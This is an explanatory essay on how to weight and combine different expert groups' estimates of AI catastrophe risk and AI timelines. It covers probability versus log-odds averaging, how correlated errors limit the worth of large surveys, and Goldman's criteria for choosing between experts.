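No group has a forecasting record good enough to settle whom to trust, so many people will want to combine the groups' estimates instead of picking one. This requires a weight for each group and a formula for combining the estimates. The weights usually affect the result more, but the formula can matter just as much when one group's estimate is close to zero.

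### Two ways to average

Suppose one group puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and another puts it at 30%. The simplest method is a weighted average of the probabilities,

$$P = \sum_i w_i\,p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is each group's estimate and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. With equal weights, the answer is 17.5%.

The main alternative averages the logarithms of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \sum_i w_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

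A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, and a 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7. With equal weights, the combined odds are $\sqrt{1/19 \times 3/7} \approx 0.15$, which is a probability of about 13%.

| Weight on the group at 30% | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5% | 6.1% |
| 25% | 11.3% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 17.5% | 13.1% |
| 75% | 23.8% | 20.2% |
| 90% | 27.5% | 25.8% |

Weights affect the combined estimate only to the extent that the groups disagree. Both averages rise by about 20 points from the top row to the bottom. At equal weights, switching formulas changes the estimate by about 4.4 points, as much as cutting the more worried group's weight from 50% to 32% would.

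The formula matters far more when one estimate is tiny. At the end of the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the median worried participant gave 20% and the median sceptic 0.12%. With equal weights, averaging the probabilities gives 10%, and averaging the log-odds gives 1.7%. In Adamczewski's example, two people say 1% and 10%. If the first changes her answer to 0.1%, the average probability falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the log-odds average falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. The larger drop makes sense if she has a good reason for such a low number, but not if she is overconfident.

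The average of the probabilities is correct if exactly one group is right and nobody knows which, because the answer is then equally likely to be 5% or 30%. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends this formula with the example of someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and has no idea which to trust. Averaging the log-odds is more consistent when new evidence arrives. If both groups see a result that doubles the odds of catastrophe, the odds given by the log-odds average also double, which raises the probability from 13% to 23%, whether one combines the estimates before or after the news. The average of the probabilities would be 30% if one combined them before the news, but 28% if afterwards.

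Averaging log-odds also fails when anyone answers 0% or 100%, as some ESPAI respondents did. A single 0% makes the average zero, and if the answers include both 0% and 100%, the average is undefined. Adamczewski tried replacing the most extreme answers with milder ones, but the result depended heavily on where he set the limit. So log-odds are more practical for combining a few group estimates than a thousand individual answers.

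For timelines, averaging the probabilities for a given date is much safer than averaging the dates. In the raw ESPAI data that Adamczewski tabulates, respondents who were asked how many years it would take for full automation of labour to have an even chance gave a median answer of 70 years. The mean was about 784,000 years, because a few people gave enormous numbers.

People who quote a survey often weight its results without noticing. Adamczewski found seven articles that cited the 2023 ESPAI's date for HLMI or for full automation of labour. Six gave only the HLMI date of 2047, which amounts to putting all the weight on that date and none on the 2116 date for full automation.

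### Why 1,000 experts may be worth three

Members of a group tend to make the same mistakes, because they read the same papers and talk to the same people. Suppose the errors of $n$ people have equal variance $\sigma^2$ and each pair of errors has a correlation of $r$. The variance of their average error is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(n-1)r]}{n}.$$

The average of $m$ independent judges would have a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges the group is worth:

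$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

If forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of each pair have a positive correlation $r$, a group of any size is worth at most $1/r$ independent forecasters. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, call such upper bounds "remarkably low".

If $r$ is 0.3, then 1,000 academics give as much information as about 3.3 independent judges, and 30 lab employees give as much as about 3.1. Surveying another 1,000 academics would raise the first figure by less than 0.01. Adding the 30 lab employees instead would raise it to 6.4 if their errors were uncorrelated with the academics' errors, and to about 4.9 if the correlation between the two groups were 0.1.

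The choice of weights has a large effect on the combined estimate. If the academics averaged 5% and the lab employees averaged 30%, counting every person equally would give 5.7%. Weighting each group by the number of independent judges it is equivalent to would give about 17%. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by the psychologists Broomell and Budescu, describes a related result by Robin Hogarth, that adding experts who lower a group's average correlation is more valuable than adding the most accurate individuals.

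Shared errors also make large surveys look more precise than they are. The 1,321 answers to ESPAI's general extinction question in 2023 had a standard deviation of 23 points, so the usual standard error of the mean is about 0.6 points. If $r$ were 0.3, the typical error would be about 15 points. Most of that error would be common to all respondents, so it wouldn't show up in the spread of their answers.

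The same problem affects AI systems used as judges. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* asked 241 models from 33 developers ESPAI's question. The models presumably learned from much of the same text, so their errors could easily be more alike than those of human experts. At a correlation of 0.6, all 241 would count as fewer than two independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies the same formula to panels of AI judges and finds the same ceiling.

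The formula applies to averages and can be too pessimistic about majority votes. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers voters who all copy a single verdict some of the time and otherwise decide independently. Adding voters still helps whenever they decide independently, however large the group already is. If experts' errors are correlated in this way, a big survey may identify the right side of a question more reliably than the formula suggests.

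### How large the correlation might be

The value 0.3 is an assumption, since nobody appears to have measured $r$ for AI researchers. Broomell and Budescu give correlations from other fields. When thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly page sales from the same five facts, their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Studies of medicine, economics and sport found correlations from 0.76 to 0.97.

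But these are correlations between people's estimates, not between their errors. Two perfect forecasters would always give the same estimates and never make an error, so the figures don't show that $r$ is close to 0.6. Measuring $r$ requires many questions with known answers, to see whether people tend to miss in the same direction on the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel could eventually supply the data.

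Until then, the evidence on $r$ is only indirect. Shared training, employers and sources of information suggest a higher $r$. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, both AI experts and superforecasters badly underestimated the same four AI achievements, so errors may well be correlated between groups as well as within them.

In Broomell and Budescu's model, the correlation between judges depends most on how closely the pieces of evidence they use are related. Computing power, test scores and AI companies' revenue have all risen together, so three researchers who each rely on a different one could reach the same conclusion and all be wrong. Careless answers lower the correlation between judges, so the very wide spread of ESPAI's answers is not good evidence that its respondents think independently.

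### Goldman's tests for choosing between experts

Someone who wants unequal weights needs a reason for them. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use when experts disagree: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

A layperson usually can't check an expert's technical premises, but she can notice when only one side keeps answering objections. This test doesn't clearly favour any group. Builders such as Amodei have replied at length to safety researchers, who have replied in turn. Academics such as Narayanan have debated people who expect faster progress. Forecasters often argue from how rarely similar things have happened, which is easy to follow but less convincing for something unprecedented.

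**Agreement.** Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she would be less likely to agree when the first expert is wrong. If $X$ and $Y$ both believe a claim $H$, the condition is

$$P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ true}) > P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ false}).$$

A guru's blind followers fail this test, however many there are. Few AI researchers are that uncritical, but colleagues at a lab, members of a safety fellowship and forecasters who share their reasoning may partly fail it. Academics are more scattered, so agreement among them would count for more, but they disagree widely about extinction risk. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people could assume independence unless they had evidence against it. Goldman replied that experts in the same field are very often influenced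 by the same third person.

**Credentials.** Academics have the most formal qualifications, and frontier-lab staff have passed demanding hiring processes, but both credentials mainly show that someone can do AI research. Safety research is a younger field with fewer established qualifications. The title of superforecaster is more relevant to prediction because people earn it by forecasting accurately, though on other subjects.

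**Interests.** Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This is a good reason for caution about an AI lab's claims about its own models. But Goldman also warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its findings to attract funding, which could apply to academics and safety researchers. Forecasters in tournaments that pay for accuracy have the least reason to distort their answers.

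Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence of expertise. Someone who can't predict an eclipse can still see one and check who predicted it. Similarly, a layperson can check forecasts of AI test results against the actual results. So far, AI experts have predicted these slightly better than superforecasters, but frontier-lab staff and safety researchers have no separate scores.

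The tests favour different groups, so a reader still has to decide how much weight to give each one. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* instead recommends giving up on the problem as Goldman poses it.

### Different weights for different questions

A group can deserve a lot of weight on one question and little on another. There is a strong case for giving weight to frontier-lab staff on next year's AI capabilities, because even a short head start covers a sizeable part of the forecasting period. There is also a good case for giving weight to forecasters, since their skill is best established on questions that resolve soon.

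A head start of two and a half months matters much less for predicting when human-level AI will arrive, because it is only about 1% of a 20-year forecast. HLMI also includes physical work, so a roboticist may know about obstacles that a pretraining engineer has never met. The case for spreading the weight across employers and subfields is therefore stronger for this question.

Estimates of catastrophe risk are harder to combine, because the risk depends both on whether powerful AI arrives and on what happens if it does. Suppose two groups give these invented estimates for the same period.

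| | Powerful AI arrives | Catastrophe if it arrives | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Safety researchers | 60% | 40% | 24% |

Averaging the two groups' final answers gives 16.5%. Someone who trusted the builders about arrival and the safety researchers about what would follow would instead multiply 90% by 40% and get 36%, well above either group's estimate. Trusting each group on the other question would give 6%, below both estimates.

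The 36% may be reasonable, since each group may be right about the part it knows best. But the groups may have different kinds of AI in mind. Builders may expect powerful AI soon because they are thinking of a weaker system, and safety researchers may give 40% because they are imagining a stronger one. The danger could also depend on the date, if a later arrival left more time for safety research. Anyone who combines estimates this way should first check that both groups mean the same kind of AI.

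### Equal weights, and who draws the groups

Equal weights are a sensible default when there is no good evidence about which group is more accurate. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, 2014) defines a crowd as wise if combining its judgments produces a smaller expected squared error than picking one member at random. The average of 5% and 30% meets this standard. If one of the two groups is exactly right, the average is off by 12.5 points, for a squared error of about 156. Picking a group at random is off by either zero or 25 points, for an expected squared error of about 313. The average's squared error is lower by the same amount, about 156, whatever the true value is, even if it falls outside the range from 5% to 30%.

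The better group's estimate would still be more accurate than the average, but no one knows which group that is, and weights based on a few test results could easily reflect luck.

The main objection to equal weights is that whoever defines the groups can change the average without anyone changing their mind. Suppose the 30% in the first example comes from safety researchers and the 5% from academics. Splitting safety researchers into those inside and outside the labs, and weighting all three groups equally, raises the average from 17.5% to 21.7%. Splitting academics into vision, language and robotics researchers instead lowers it to 11.3%.

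In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the combined estimate depends on how much weight each of the four groups gets. The groups' average probabilities of an "extremely bad" outcome from HLMI were 18%, 24%, 6% and 8%.

| Method of combining the answers | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| Count every respondent equally | 17% |
| Give the four groups equal weight | 14% |
| Merge the two kinds of conference, then give the three groups equal weight | 12% |
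| Merge the Greek association and the most cited authors, then give the three groups equal weight | 16% |

The best way to group experts is by shared errors rather than job titles. In *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), experts who are perfect copies of one another split one expert's weight, so adding more copies doesn't change the combined estimate. Similarly, if 1,000 academics count as 3.3 independent judges, splitting them into two departments of 500 doesn't make them count as 6.6, because academics in both departments still make many of the same mistakes.

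That reply depends on knowing the correlations, which nobody has measured for AI researchers. Without them, people who use equal weights can at least choose the groups before seeing the answers and publish the results for a few other reasonable groupings.
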